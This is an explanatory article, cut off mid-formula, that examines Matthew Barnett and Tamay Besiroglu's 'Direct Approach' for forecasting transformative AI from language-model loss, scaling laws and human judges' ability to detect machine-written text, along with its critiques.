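# Matthew Barnett's method for forecasting transformative AI from language-model loss

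## What the method tries to predict, and from what

The Direct Approach is a method for estimating when transformative AI will arrive. Matthew Barnett of the research institute Epoch proposed it in February 2023 and developed it with his colleague Tamay Besiroglu. Transformative AI (TAI) means AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The method starts from a language model's error at predicting text, which developers already track. It estimates how small that error must become before an expert reader can no longer tell long passages by the model from passages by a person. Published formulas relate the error to the amount of computation used in training, so a target error implies a quantity of computation. Trends in spending, chips and algorithms then suggest when someone could afford that much computation.

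Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023) uses scientific research as its running example of a transformative task, simplified to writing high-quality research papers. In replies to readers, he narrowed the target further, saying that the method directly predicts when language models will reason reliably over long stretches of text. The claim that an economic transformation would follow is an extra assumption, which he called questionable and did not defend.

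### Loss, compute and the scaling law

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At every position in a text, a model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its cross-entropy loss measures how poorly it predicts real text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 1.94 nats corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.94, or roughly 7, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

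Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A training run takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of training tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to just over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

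L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose. The second term is the penalty for a finite network, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the model this scaling law is usually named after, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. The size penalty is about 0.08 nats and the data penalty about 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94.

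Barnett's method uses the reducible loss, which is the 0.25 above E. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the text itself plus the KL divergence, the average evidence per token that distinguishes the model's text from human text. If E is the entropy of human text, the reducible loss is the KL divergence.

An early commenter on the post objected to treating E as the true entropy of text, arguing that it is only the loss floor for a particular architecture, training regime and dataset. Barnett replied that the floor should approach the true entropy if the family of models is rich enough, but he granted that Hoffmann and colleagues' models probably fall short of this, for instance because they see only a limited stretch of preceding text. In that case E is higher than the true entropy, and the reducible loss understates how far model text is from human text.

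The fitted value of E has also changed. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, including Barnett, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure, fitted the formula again and got E = 1.82. The original team's optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed exponents added to the error. For Chinchilla, the new fit gives a total loss of 1.97, hardly different from before, but the reducible part, which this method depends on, drops by about a third, from 0.25 to about 0.16. The optimal split of compute between model size and data under the law also changes, from about 70 training tokens per parameter to about 20.

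### The 2021 forecast

Barnett's first attempt, in 2021, used trends over time instead of a scaling law. He took record results on eight text-prediction benchmarks: Penn Treebank (by word and, separately, by character), WikiText-2, WikiText-103, One Billion Word, enwik8, Text8 and the Hutter Prize. He drew a straight line through each series and calculated when it would reach "human level".

For that level he borrowed Claude Shannon's early-1950s estimate of the entropy of English, 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, and used 0.6 for his headline results. The crossing dates ran from November 2021 for WikiText-103 to November 2034 for Penn Treebank by character, with an average of December 2024. Barnett presented the result as a timeline of less than a decade, with the mid-2020s as the model's prediction. He concluded more cautiously that either the trends would soon break down or human-level language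 models would likely arrive in the next decade or two. He also warned that the result came from a linear regression and was not his considered view.

The method's weak point was its target, because Shannon used people's guesses to bound the performance of a perfect predictor rather than to measure human performance. Barnett noted that a model at that limit would, strictly speaking, be superhuman. He was somewhat reassured by a separate figure for people, a perplexity of about 12 per word, which roughly agreed with Shannon's lower estimate.

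That figure is poorly supported. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced it to a 2017 study in which people rated sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human") rather than predicting text. The 2017 researchers fitted a cubic curve to the scores of some weak language models and extended it far beyond the data to the point where human text would lie.

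### How well people predict the next token

Shlegeris and colleagues measured directly how well people predict the next token. In their first game, 60 people guessed each next token in random passages of web text, seeing the right answer after each guess. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data (49% in the team's earlier forum write-up), and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, so people may have scored lower partly because of the odd way tokenisers split text.

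Language models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens rather than to make a single best guess, so a second game estimated human perplexity. Because nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, 54 participants saw a prompt and two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small, and gave the odds that a particular one was real. The researchers used 1,640 such comparisons to estimate the probability that people assign to the true token. Human perplexity was worse than that of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This result is less reliable than the first game's because the estimate assumes that everyone shares one probability distribution, some players found the scoring confusing, and it is hard to tell people who are bad at stating odds from people who are bad at language.

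Commenters on the forum version, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, objected that the players had only hours of training, whereas Go champions train for years. They also suggested that the brain may predict language very well internally but be unable to report its predictions through a website.

Reading times avoid this problem, because readers slow down at unexpected words without any practice. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) compares many models with such data. As models get better at prediction, the probabilities they assign to words at first match human slowdowns more closely. Past a certain point the match gets worse, because the models assign high probability to words that readers do not expect. Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory, since models retain facts such as Elvis Presley's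 birthplace from trillions of words of training, while an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Reading speed is an indirect measure of prediction, but these results agree with those from the games.

Small models surpassed people at next-token prediction while their writing was still plainly worse. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to assign probability to all the plausible ones. Models matched human perplexity years ago without becoming transformative, so reaching that level is not a useful threshold for forecasting transformative AI.

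In a comment under the forum version, Barnett had already argued that a better yardstick is the perplexity at which a human judge can no longer reliably tell a long generated text from a real one. He added that a robot trained to imitate tennis players reaches human level when it plays as well as they do, not when it predicts their next muscle movement better than a person could. The researchers replied that they wanted to compare people and models on the models' own training task. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't rebut his point for anyone who wants to forecast useful work.

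### How close to E is close enough

The scaling law exposed a second fault in the 2021 forecast. Barnett had equated human level with the entropy of text, which is E in the formula. But A/N^α and B/D^β shrink toward zero as N and D grow, without ever reaching it. On the published exponents, and with compute divided optimally between model size and data, each halving of the reducible loss requires about 90 times as much compute. Taken literally, the 2021 definition means that human-level performance would require infinite compute, even though most of the straight lines on Barnett's charts crossed the threshold within a few years.

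His solution was to set human level slightly above E. The 2023 work is an attempt to estimate that distance from a judge's ability to tell model text from human text.

### The comparison with Bio Anchors

Barnett hoped to improve on the forecast in Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a transformative system from biological quantities such as the size of the human brain. She combined six such anchors into one distribution, then estimated when that much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) would be affordable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives her median as 2050. Epoch AI's *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* gives it as 2052, and rates Bio Anchors the most compelling of the models it covers that are based on how AI progress itself works.

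Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, object that Cotra's distribution for training compute spans more than 20 orders of magnitude and rests on numerous free variables. It also covers only human-level AI, with no forecasts for lesser milestones, so nobody can check it against the record. In the post, Barnett adds that Cotra used single estimates for algorithmic progress and for the fall in hardware prices, which makes the final answer look more certain than it should. This is compatible with the complaint about width, because a distribution can be too wide in one input and too narrow in others.

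Cotra had considered extrapolating AI capabilities directly but set the idea aside because it was unclear what the vertical axis of such a chart would measure. Barnett uses loss for that axis. He claims three advantages: the model has fewer free parameters, it can be tested in the near term because it applies to ordinary tasks as well as transformative ones, and experiments on how well people detect machine-generated text could considerably reduce its uncertainty.

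As one commenter pointed out, Barnett replaces only one part of Cotra's Bio Anchors model, the estimate of how much compute is required. He keeps its trends in price-performance, spending and algorithms, which the commenter considered its useful core. Barnett wrote that his approach "might end up being useless for forecasting TAI" and called this the most likely outcome, but he hoped it would still be a better foundation than the existing models, which he thought were probably worse. The defects he listed include a "somewhat dubious" interpretation of loss and the fact that the method yields only a soft upper bound, meaning a compute level that should be enough, although less may do.

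### The publications

Four documents go by the name of the Direct Approach, and they differ. Barnett's post came first, in February 2023, and linked to a fuller technical report. The report, co-written with Besiroglu, is also dated February 2023, but its reference list includes a chess statistics page accessed on 25 April, so the surviving text is a later revision. An outside assessment, *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), appeared on Nuño Sempere's site on 28 April. It called the approach elegant but warned that scaling laws have many degrees of freedom.

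Epoch also published a blog post by both authors, "The Direct Approach". The personal reading log *What I Read* (2023, entry for 28 September) quotes its opening. The fourth item is Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, which turns the compute estimate into probabilities by year. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* dates its release to May 2023. Epoch AI lowered the model's compute requirement in July 2023 to allow for the upper bound, changed the growth rates for investment and algorithms in October, and disabled the interactive controls in March 2024. Figures quoted as "the Direct Approach forecast" may therefore differ by version.

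### The argument in four premises

The first two premises turn a task into a target loss, the third turns the loss into compute, and the fourth supplies the date.

1. Reducible loss measures distinguishability. The loss above E is the evidence per token against the model's text, so it fixes how much text a judge must read to detect the model, after a correction for human judges being slower than ideal ones.
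2. Indistinguishability over a long enough text implies competence. If a model's research papers had some defect that a human expert's lack, a skilled judge could use the defect to identify them. The converse does not hold, since a superhuman Go program is easy to tell from a person.
3. Scaling laws hold far beyond the tested range. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs to models of up to about 16 billion parameters trained largely on internet text, and the method extends the curve by many orders of magnitude in compute, to tasks such as scientific writing.
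4. Compute and algorithms keep improving on trend. Spending on training runs, the price-performance of hardware and the efficiency of algorithms must all continue to grow at something like their historical rates, at least until the required compute comes within reach.

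## How loss becomes a length of text and an amount of compute

The first premise links a model's loss to the amount of text a reader needs to tell that the model wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu derive the link from Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure from the 1940s for examining samples one at a time and stopping once the evidence is strong enough.

### The ideal judge

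Let p be the distribution of human text and q the model's distribution. The reducible loss is then the KL divergence D(p‖q), provided that the irreducible loss E is the entropy of human text.

An ideal judge knows exactly how likely a person (p) and the model (q) are to write each token, given the text before it. She receives a text that is equally likely to come from either, so her log-odds start at zero. For each token, she adds ln(p/q). If a person was twice as likely as the model to write that token, she adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in favour of a human author. When a person did write the text, she adds D(p‖q) nats per token on average. Individual tokens can move the total either way, but it tends toward the right answer as the text gets longer.

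She stops when her confidence reaches a set level γ, which happens when the total hits +ln(γ/(1−γ)) or the same number below zero. At 90% confidence the boundaries are ±ln 9, about 2.2 nats. She ends at the right boundary with probability γ and at the wrong one otherwise, so the expected total when she stops is (2γ−1)·ln(γ/(1−γ)). Wald showed that this total equals the expected number of tokens multiplied by the average evidence per token. Dividing gives:

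expected tokens ≈ (2γ−1) · ln(γ/(1−γ)) / reducible loss

At 90% confidence, the numerator is 0.8 × 2.197, or 1.76. At 99% confidence, it is 4.5. Halving the reducible loss doubles the amount of text the judge needs.

Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, derives nearly the same formula, but notes that when the judge is reading the model's text, the average evidence per token is D(q‖p) rather than D(p‖q), and training loss doesn't measure D(q‖p). Liu treats the two quantities as equal once the model is close enough to human.

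Some evidence counts against this shortcut for long texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had untuned models of up to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages and stories. The models' loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from token to token, but the entropy of their own output kept rising, because each odd token they produced became part of the context for the next. This drift was almost as bad in larger models as in small ones. If it makes model text easier to spot as the text gets longer, the formula overstates how long a model can pass as human.

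### k-performance and the slowdown factor

No human judge knows these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore define a model's k-performance as the average number of tokens a given judge needs to reliably distinguish its output from a human expert's. In their chess example, the unit is a move instead of a token. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise a program, and most games end well before that, the program is hard to distinguish from a grandmaster in any single game.

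The method assumes that a human judge updates like an ideal judge, but with every update divided by a constant called the slowdown factor. A judge with a factor of 10 needs ten times as much text as the ideal judge. An alternative model is a judge who notices only a random tenth of the evidence, and whose log-odds move at the same average speed. Poorer judges are easier to fool, so the method estimates that less compute is needed.

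### A worked example

We calculated these figures from the published formulas. If Chinchilla's training budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOP is split optimally between parameters and data under the scaling law, the published constants give a reducible loss of about 0.24 nats. An ideal judge therefore needs 1.76/0.24, or about 7 tokens. A judge who is 53 times slower (the median guess at Epoch) needs about 390 tokens, or roughly 300 words.

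Epoch AI estimates that an average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. For a model to pass at that length with the same judge, its reducible loss must fall to about 0.017 nats, which takes roughly 2×10^31 FLOP. The middle of Epoch's distribution for the required horizon is about 21,000 tokens, which would take about 10^35 FLOP.

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss at 5.76×10^23 FLOP | 0.24 nats | 0.16 nats |
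| Tokens an ideal judge needs (90% confidence) | 7 | 11 |
| Tokens a judge 53 times slower needs | 390 | 590 |
| Exponent linking k-performance to compute | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Compute to pass for 5,600 tokens | 2×10^31 FLOP | 2×10^29 FLOP |
| Compute to pass for 21,000 tokens | 10^35 FLOP | 3×10^32 FLOP |

The compute required rises so steeply because k-performance grows as a small power of compute. With the best split between model size and data, the exponent is αβ/(α+β), or about 0.15. Doubling the length of text over which a model can pass therefore takes about 90 times as much compute, or about 50 times with the refitted constants. Barnett and Besiroglu's chart shows this power law as a straight line because both axes are logarithmic, although they call the relationship "linear".

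### What the replication changed

The right-hand column uses the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained when they refitted the scaling law. The original team had averaged the Huber loss, a measure of misfit that limits the influence of outliers, over the data points instead of summing it. This made the loss values so small that their optimiser stopped early. The same fault explains why their confidence intervals were too narrow. They gave the exponent for optimal model size as between 0.454 and 0.455, but that precision would require around 600,000 training runs, and they probably had fewer than 500.

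Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset, but it has little effect on the paper-length requirement, which is still about 10^31 FLOP with the original unrounded values. Nearly all of the hundredfold drop comes from the better fit.

The research group Convergence Analysis describes a similar drop in *Now THIS is forecasting*. It put the new constants into Epoch's notebook, which also models uncertainty about the other inputs, and the median compute requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP.

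The refit has its own weaknesses. Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss off the coloured chart only to within about 0.01 nats, and they left out five outlying runs. Their standard error on E is 0.03 nats, nearly twice the reducible loss that the paper-length target allows. With an error this large, nobody could tell from a model's measured loss whether it had reached the target. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that differences in training set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. A later check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), found that the advice on dividing compute between parameters and data is robust, but the Direct Approach needs the curve itself to hold many orders of magnitude further out.

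### Whether E is the entropy of text

Hoffmann and colleagues write that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". A later result gives some support to the commenter who called it only the floor for one architecture and training regime. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to models that fill in text in many places at once instead of writing from left to right, and finds a higher irreducible loss than Chinchilla's. The two sets of models were trained on different data, so their losses are only roughly comparable. The result is also compatible with Barnett's reply.

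But Barnett granted that E is probably too high, and even a very small excess would invalidate the calculation. Suppose the true entropy is just 0.02 nats per token below E. The KL divergence could then never fall below 0.02, and a judge 53 times slower than ideal would need at most about 4,700 tokens, on average, to detect the model. That is shorter than a paper, so no amount of compute would be enough for that family of models. Models that use more context might have a lower minimum divergence, but they would need their own scaling law.

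Independent estimates of the entropy of English are far too rough to settle the matter. Liu converts the published E to 0.54 bits per character and compares it with other figures, including one of 0.7 ± 0.2 from text compression. That margin is about 0.6 nats per token, more than twice Chinchilla's reducible loss. Better compressors or predictors wouldn't be enough either, because they give only upper bounds on entropy, and there is no general way to approach the true value from below.

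### Whether the evidence adds up evenly

Wald's result assumes independent samples, but the words in a text depend on one another. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat language as stationary (its statistics are the same throughout) and ergodic (one long enough sample is representative of the whole). Under these assumptions, the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem guarantees that the evidence per token approaches a constant as the text grows. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that real language doesn't meet these conditions, since a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back, but defend the assumption as a useful approximation.

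The approximation is better the faster the average settles. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four models predict text as they see more of what came before. On web pages, prediction was still improving at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, though on poems it did seem to level off. An average paper is about 25,000 characters long, so the theorem's constant rate may not appear within a single paper. This is compatible with language being stationary and ergodic, but it makes the limit a poor guide at the lengths that matter here. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) also notes that entropy estimates for language converge extremely slowly.

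Scheibner and colleagues also watched one model during training and found that it learned to use nearby text quickly but distant text only slowly. A disproportionate share of a model's remaining errors may therefore be in long-range structure, such as whether a paper's conclusion follows from its methods. A loss averaged over all positions would not show this, so a judge could identify the model sooner than the formula implies.

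### Whether human judges are merely slow

Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* accepts most of these assumptions as reasonable approximations, though he is unsure what ergodicity would mean for texts that contain new discoveries. The slowdown factor irritated him because judges who knew they were slow could estimate their own factor and correct for it. He thinks it more likely that people also have an error rate, meaning they sometimes take evidence for one side as evidence for the other.

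Experiments that make readers choose after a fixed amount of text can test this. Dividing every update by 53 doesn't change whether the total is positive or negative, so a judge who was only slow would be right exactly as often as the ideal judge, which after several hundred tokens means almost always. Most readers in experiments do little better than chance, so they must be missing evidence or misreading it. A judge who notices only a fraction of the evidence fits these results better than one who is only slow. Misreading is worse for the method, because a judge who misreads enough of the evidence may never reach the right answer, however much text there is.

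Sempere's other objection concerns rare giveaways, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. The derivation assumes that the judge's confidence is just at the threshold when she stops. If a model's output is nearly perfect apart from an occasional giveaway, she learns almost nothing for a long time, and then a single giveaway raises her confidence far above the threshold. He did not expect this to introduce much error.

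Text that gives a model away can add very little to its training loss. A model could match people perfectly except that once in every thousand tokens it writes something no person would. Human text never contains this giveaway, so the model's loss on human text rises by only about 0.001 nats. The formula then gives 1,760 tokens for an ideal judge and about 93,000 for one 53 times slower, but anyone who recognised the giveaway would catch the model after about 1,000. In a case like this, the method's compute estimate is too low and is no longer an upper bound.

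### What is known about the slowdown factor

Epoch AI polled its own staff to get a distribution for the slowdown factor. The median is 53, the 15th percentile is about 10 and the 85th is about 290. Epoch AI calls the factor perhaps the most subjective of the model's inputs. With the published constants, lowering it from 290 to 10 raises the compute needed for a paper from about 3×10^26 FLOP to about 10^36.

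*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* suggests choosing the slowdown factor informally, by estimating the length of text over which Chinchilla can reason coherently about 90% of the time and finding the factor that gives that length. Someone who thinks Chinchilla can manage a tweet but not a short blog post should pick a factor of at least 10 but below 50. Barnett used this reasoning to reach a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, with 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. However, coherence is a judgement about competence, while the slowdown factor is supposed to describe detection, so this approach assumes the link between the two that the method's second premise is meant to supply.

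Barnett and Besiroglu's report proposes, in Appendix B, a proper experiment to measure the factor. Volunteers press a key to reveal a text one word at a time and signal when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They earn rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time, and they practise until they are experienced. The factor is the number of words they need divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating the experiment with different models would show whether the factor is constant.

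Liu objects that nobody can calculate how an ideal judge would perform in the comparison, because that requires the exact probability that a person would write a given phrase, including phrases that appear in no corpus. He suggests having volunteers tell two language models apart instead, perhaps the same model at two sampling temperatures, because those probabilities are known. The ideal judge's performance could then be calculated, but people might be better or worse at telling a model from a person than at telling two models apart.

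Liu also made a rough estimate from "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. He counted 30 to 50 tokens from each side and took players to be right 60% to 70% of the time, which gives 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. For GPT-4, trained with about 2×10^25 FLOP, the scaling law gives 0.14 nats per token for an ideal judge. Dividing this by the players' figures gives a slowdown factor of 5 to 14. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people played, and that they were right in 68% of all games but only 60% of games against bots. With only the 60% figure, Liu's calculation gives a factor of about 10 to 17. Even the order of magnitude is uncertain, because the bots ran on several different models and only GPT-4 had a usable compute estimate.

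### Recent tests of human judges

Newer experiments mostly show how much judges differ. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which people identified AI-written self-presentations 50% to 52% of the time. It also cites work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Expertise in the subject doesn't seem to help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones, and another in which eight spine surgeons could not tell AI-written application statements from real ones.

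People who often use language models are much better at detecting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, gave readers 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half were written by AI, each matched to a human article by title and length. In the first batch, four people who rarely or never wrote with such tools caught 57% of the AI articles and mistook about half of the human articles for AI. Five who often wrote with them caught 93% and mislabelled around 4% of the human articles. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of those five was wrong once. Since the method calls for a trained judge with tools and time, these five resemble that judge more than the thousands who guessed at random.

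Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games in which an interrogator chatted with a person and a model at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which one was human. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36% when it was told only to convince the interrogator that it was human. The median game had eight messages, far less text than a research paper.

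None of these results converts cleanly into a slowdown factor, because the calculation requires the actual distance between the model's text and human text. The scaling law gives that distance only for a model trained purely to predict text and sampled from its full distribution. Companies tune their chat models further, and Cao and colleagues found that such tuning makes output less varied and raises the loss on human text. Russell and colleagues' expert readers relied heavily on chatbots' stock vocabulary and formulaic structure, and three of the five batches they read came from models set to always pick the likeliest next token, which people do not do. In Jones and Bergen's games, a change of prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success while its training loss stayed the same.

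These problems don't all bias Liu's estimate in the same direction. Tuning probably put the bots further from human text than the scaling law implies, and players could ask revealing questions, so the factor for someone passively reading an untuned model's text could well be higher than 14. But the bots also played human characters, which would have made them harder to spot and raised the estimate.

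## Whether text that passes for human shows human competence

A model that experts cannot tell from a colleague matters to the forecast only if it can also do the colleague's work. Barnett and Besiroglu's fundamental assumption, as they call it, is that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if nobody can tell a model's output from a human's, the model must be at least as competent as the human. Alan Turing's 1950 Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, relies on the same intuition.

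The argument is that a judge could identify a model by any mistake that experts don't make, so a model that no judge can identify makes no such mistakes.

In the chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise that the opponent is a program. Barnett and Besiroglu infer that the program plays about as well as a grandmaster, or possibly better, because a grandmaster would have spotted habitually weak play sooner. The compute needed to train a program to this level is therefore enough to produce grandmaster-level chess.

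### Why the result is only an upper bound

An AI can be competent without passing for a person, as superhuman Go programs are. Imitating experts is also harder than matching their skill, since the model has to reproduce their habits and typical errors too. Convergence Analysis adds that AI might transform society by some route other than science before it can imitate scientists.

The bound is soft because it holds only if the premises and chosen parameter values are correct. Nobody knows how far it lies above the true requirement. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to exceed a few orders of magnitude, as long as models that write one token at a time remain the dominant approach. Barnett was less confident. He wrote in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that the bound might be so far above the true requirement that the approach would be "fairly useless".

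Liu infers from the size of the bound that the first human-level AI won't be a scaled-up GPT, and that developers will have to add something, such as better data or a better architecture. With a slowdown factor of 10, he estimates that GPT-4 could pass for human for about 150 words. Doing so for a 4,000-word paper would take some two billion times as much compute, at a cost of about 200 years of global GDP. Liu doesn't take this to mean that human-level AI is centuries away.

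Readers can easily mistake a bound of this kind for a forecast. A commenter on *A compute based framework for thinking about the future* complained that upper-bound assumptions seemed to be serving as an overall estimate. Barnett replied that his own distribution was centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and had a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. He thought this made sense after a downward adjustment.

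### Why a scientific paper, and why its length

Epoch AI chose science because cheap automated research would probably speed up economic growth considerably. According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch's researchers also thought automating science was the most likely way for software alone to be transformative, and that writing papers was the hardest bottleneck. Barnett granted that research involves forming hypotheses, designing experiments and collecting data. But he argued that if a system's papers are high-quality and free of fraud, the process that produced them presumably performs all those steps reliably.

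The required horizon is meant to be the length over which the most complex reasoning in the task emerges. Barnett put this at roughly the length of a paper, between 3,000 and 10,000 words. Epoch AI's figure of 5,600 tokens is based on a study of 120 million papers, in which the average length in 2014 was 8.4 pages. Epoch AI assumed 500 words per page and 0.75 words per token.

Convergence Analysis suggests that a model might have to fool the judge over a larger body of literature than one paper before anyone should call it indistinguishable from a scientist. The choice of horizon matters because each tenfold increase multiplies the compute by about 3 million with the published constants, or about 400,000 with the refitted ones. Barnett and Besiroglu think uncertainty about the horizon may be even larger than uncertainty about the scaling law. They propose to calibrate the horizon on noughts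 and crosses, chess and Go by comparing the method's predictions with the compute developers needed to master each game.

A commenter on Barnett's post objected that the reasoning behind a discovery may be much longer than the text that reports it. The equations that describe nature are short, but finding one means keeping many things in mind. Papers also leave out most of the failed attempts that led to them. If the relevant length is that of a project's notebooks, perhaps a hundred times the length of the paper, the compute requirement rises by a factor of about 10^13 with the published constants. Epoch AI's 80% range for the horizon, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, reaches only about 40 papers' worth of text, so it covers smaller increases in length but not a hundredfold increase.

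### What a slow judge lets through

The argument from defects holds only if the judge can exploit any defect, but the forecast uses a human judge with a median slowdown factor of 53. The following calculation of what that difference permits is our own.

An ideal judge needs about 1.76 nats of evidence to tell model text from human text with 90% confidence, so a judge 53 times slower needs about 93 nats. Under the method, a model therefore counts as able to write 5,600-token papers even if each paper contains about 93 nats of detectable difference from human writing.

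Suppose a paper depends on one crucial step that human experts almost always get right, and the model gives the correct step a probability of 1%. This adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the model's total loss on the paper, which averages to less than 0.001 nats per token. If the model matched human text perfectly everywhere else, it could have twenty such weaknesses in every paper and still meet the target, even though it would get all twenty steps right only about once in 10^40 attempts.

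An ideal judge's allowance is far too small for even one such step, but it still permits a model that gets a single crucial step right only 17% of the time, because −ln 0.17 is about 1.76. The argument is therefore exact only when the divergence is zero. The error is limited with an ideal judge, but a slow judge's allowance can be large enough to permit complete failure at the task, in which case the calculated compute is no longer an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

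The best reply is that Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to be "arbitrarily strong", with various tools or unlimited time. A mathematician with a proof checker would find a false step without needing 93 nats of evidence. Even without tools, experts probably notice errors in their own field faster than they notice odd word frequencies, and a single slowdown factor cannot represent that difference.

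This reply preserves the premise but changes the forecast. If the judge is strong enough to exploit every defect, the slowdown factor has to be close to 1. With the published constants, the compute needed for a paper then rises from 2×10^31 to about 3×10^42 FLOP, which is above the 10^40 that Barnett considered a reasonable hard upper bound. With the refitted constants, it is about 10^39 FLOP.

A defender could instead argue that most of the 93 nats would come from harmless differences in wording. That may be true, but nobody has measured how much of a model's remaining loss comes from style and how much from substance. Scheibner and colleagues found that models learn to use distant text slowly, which suggests that much of the loss could come from the structure of the argument.

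### Experiments and new discoveries

Another commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* pointed out that most science requires observing the world, which is why laboratories spend so much on equipment. He wondered whether some of the "irreducible" loss might become reducible for a system that could run experiments. Barnett agreed that science takes more than good thinking.

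The commenter's suggestion is more damaging than this exchange implies. If 30% of trials of a certain type of drug succeed, and nothing written beforehand indicates which ones, then a model that invents its trials and reports success in 30% of them matches the distribution of published text exactly. Its reducible loss can be zero, because E includes the uncertainty about each result. Yet its papers give doctors no information about which drugs work. Barnett wrote that a model with zero divergence could directly substitute for scientific researchers, but this is true only if the model has access to the same experiments or the task doesn't need them. A judge could expose the invented results by repeating the trials, but not by measuring the loss.

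One commenter argued that the formula might measure only the ability to "coherently rehash" what people already know, because important papers go beyond all past papers and so are not samples from their distribution. Barnett called this a good point but replied that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably, and that GPT-3.5 could already write original poetry. Poetry is weak evidence here, since a poem can be new without being correct. Loss on ordinary text also doesn't separate knowing how to do many things from working out something one doesn't know how to do, a distinction another reader drew. He proposed giving a model only the information available to Newton and seeing whether it could find equivalent laws of motion.

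### Which text the loss measures

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to web text, and a reader asked what happens as scientific papers become a smaller share of the training data. The overall loss could keep falling without any gain in scientific ability. If science makes up 1% of the text, a reducible loss of one nat per token on scientific papers, four times Chinchilla's average, would add only 0.01 nats to the overall figure, less than the target of 0.017 for a paper-length horizon.

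The premise also implies only that a model is as competent as the people who wrote the text. A model whose writing is indistinguishable from that of typical web writers may be no better at science than they are. Barnett conceded that he had no scaling data for scientific tasks and hoped that someone would supply it. With such data, the method could use the loss on scientific papers alone, which would largely answer this objection but not the one about experiments.

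Barnett was unsure how much one could learn about a model's abilities from its loss alone, and thought forecasters might eventually need benchmark results. One reader was more optimistic, having found that losses calculated from the Chinchilla law correlated well with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

Later research partly supports both of them. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They found that accuracy Q follows a simple law in training compute C:

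−log Q = A/C^α

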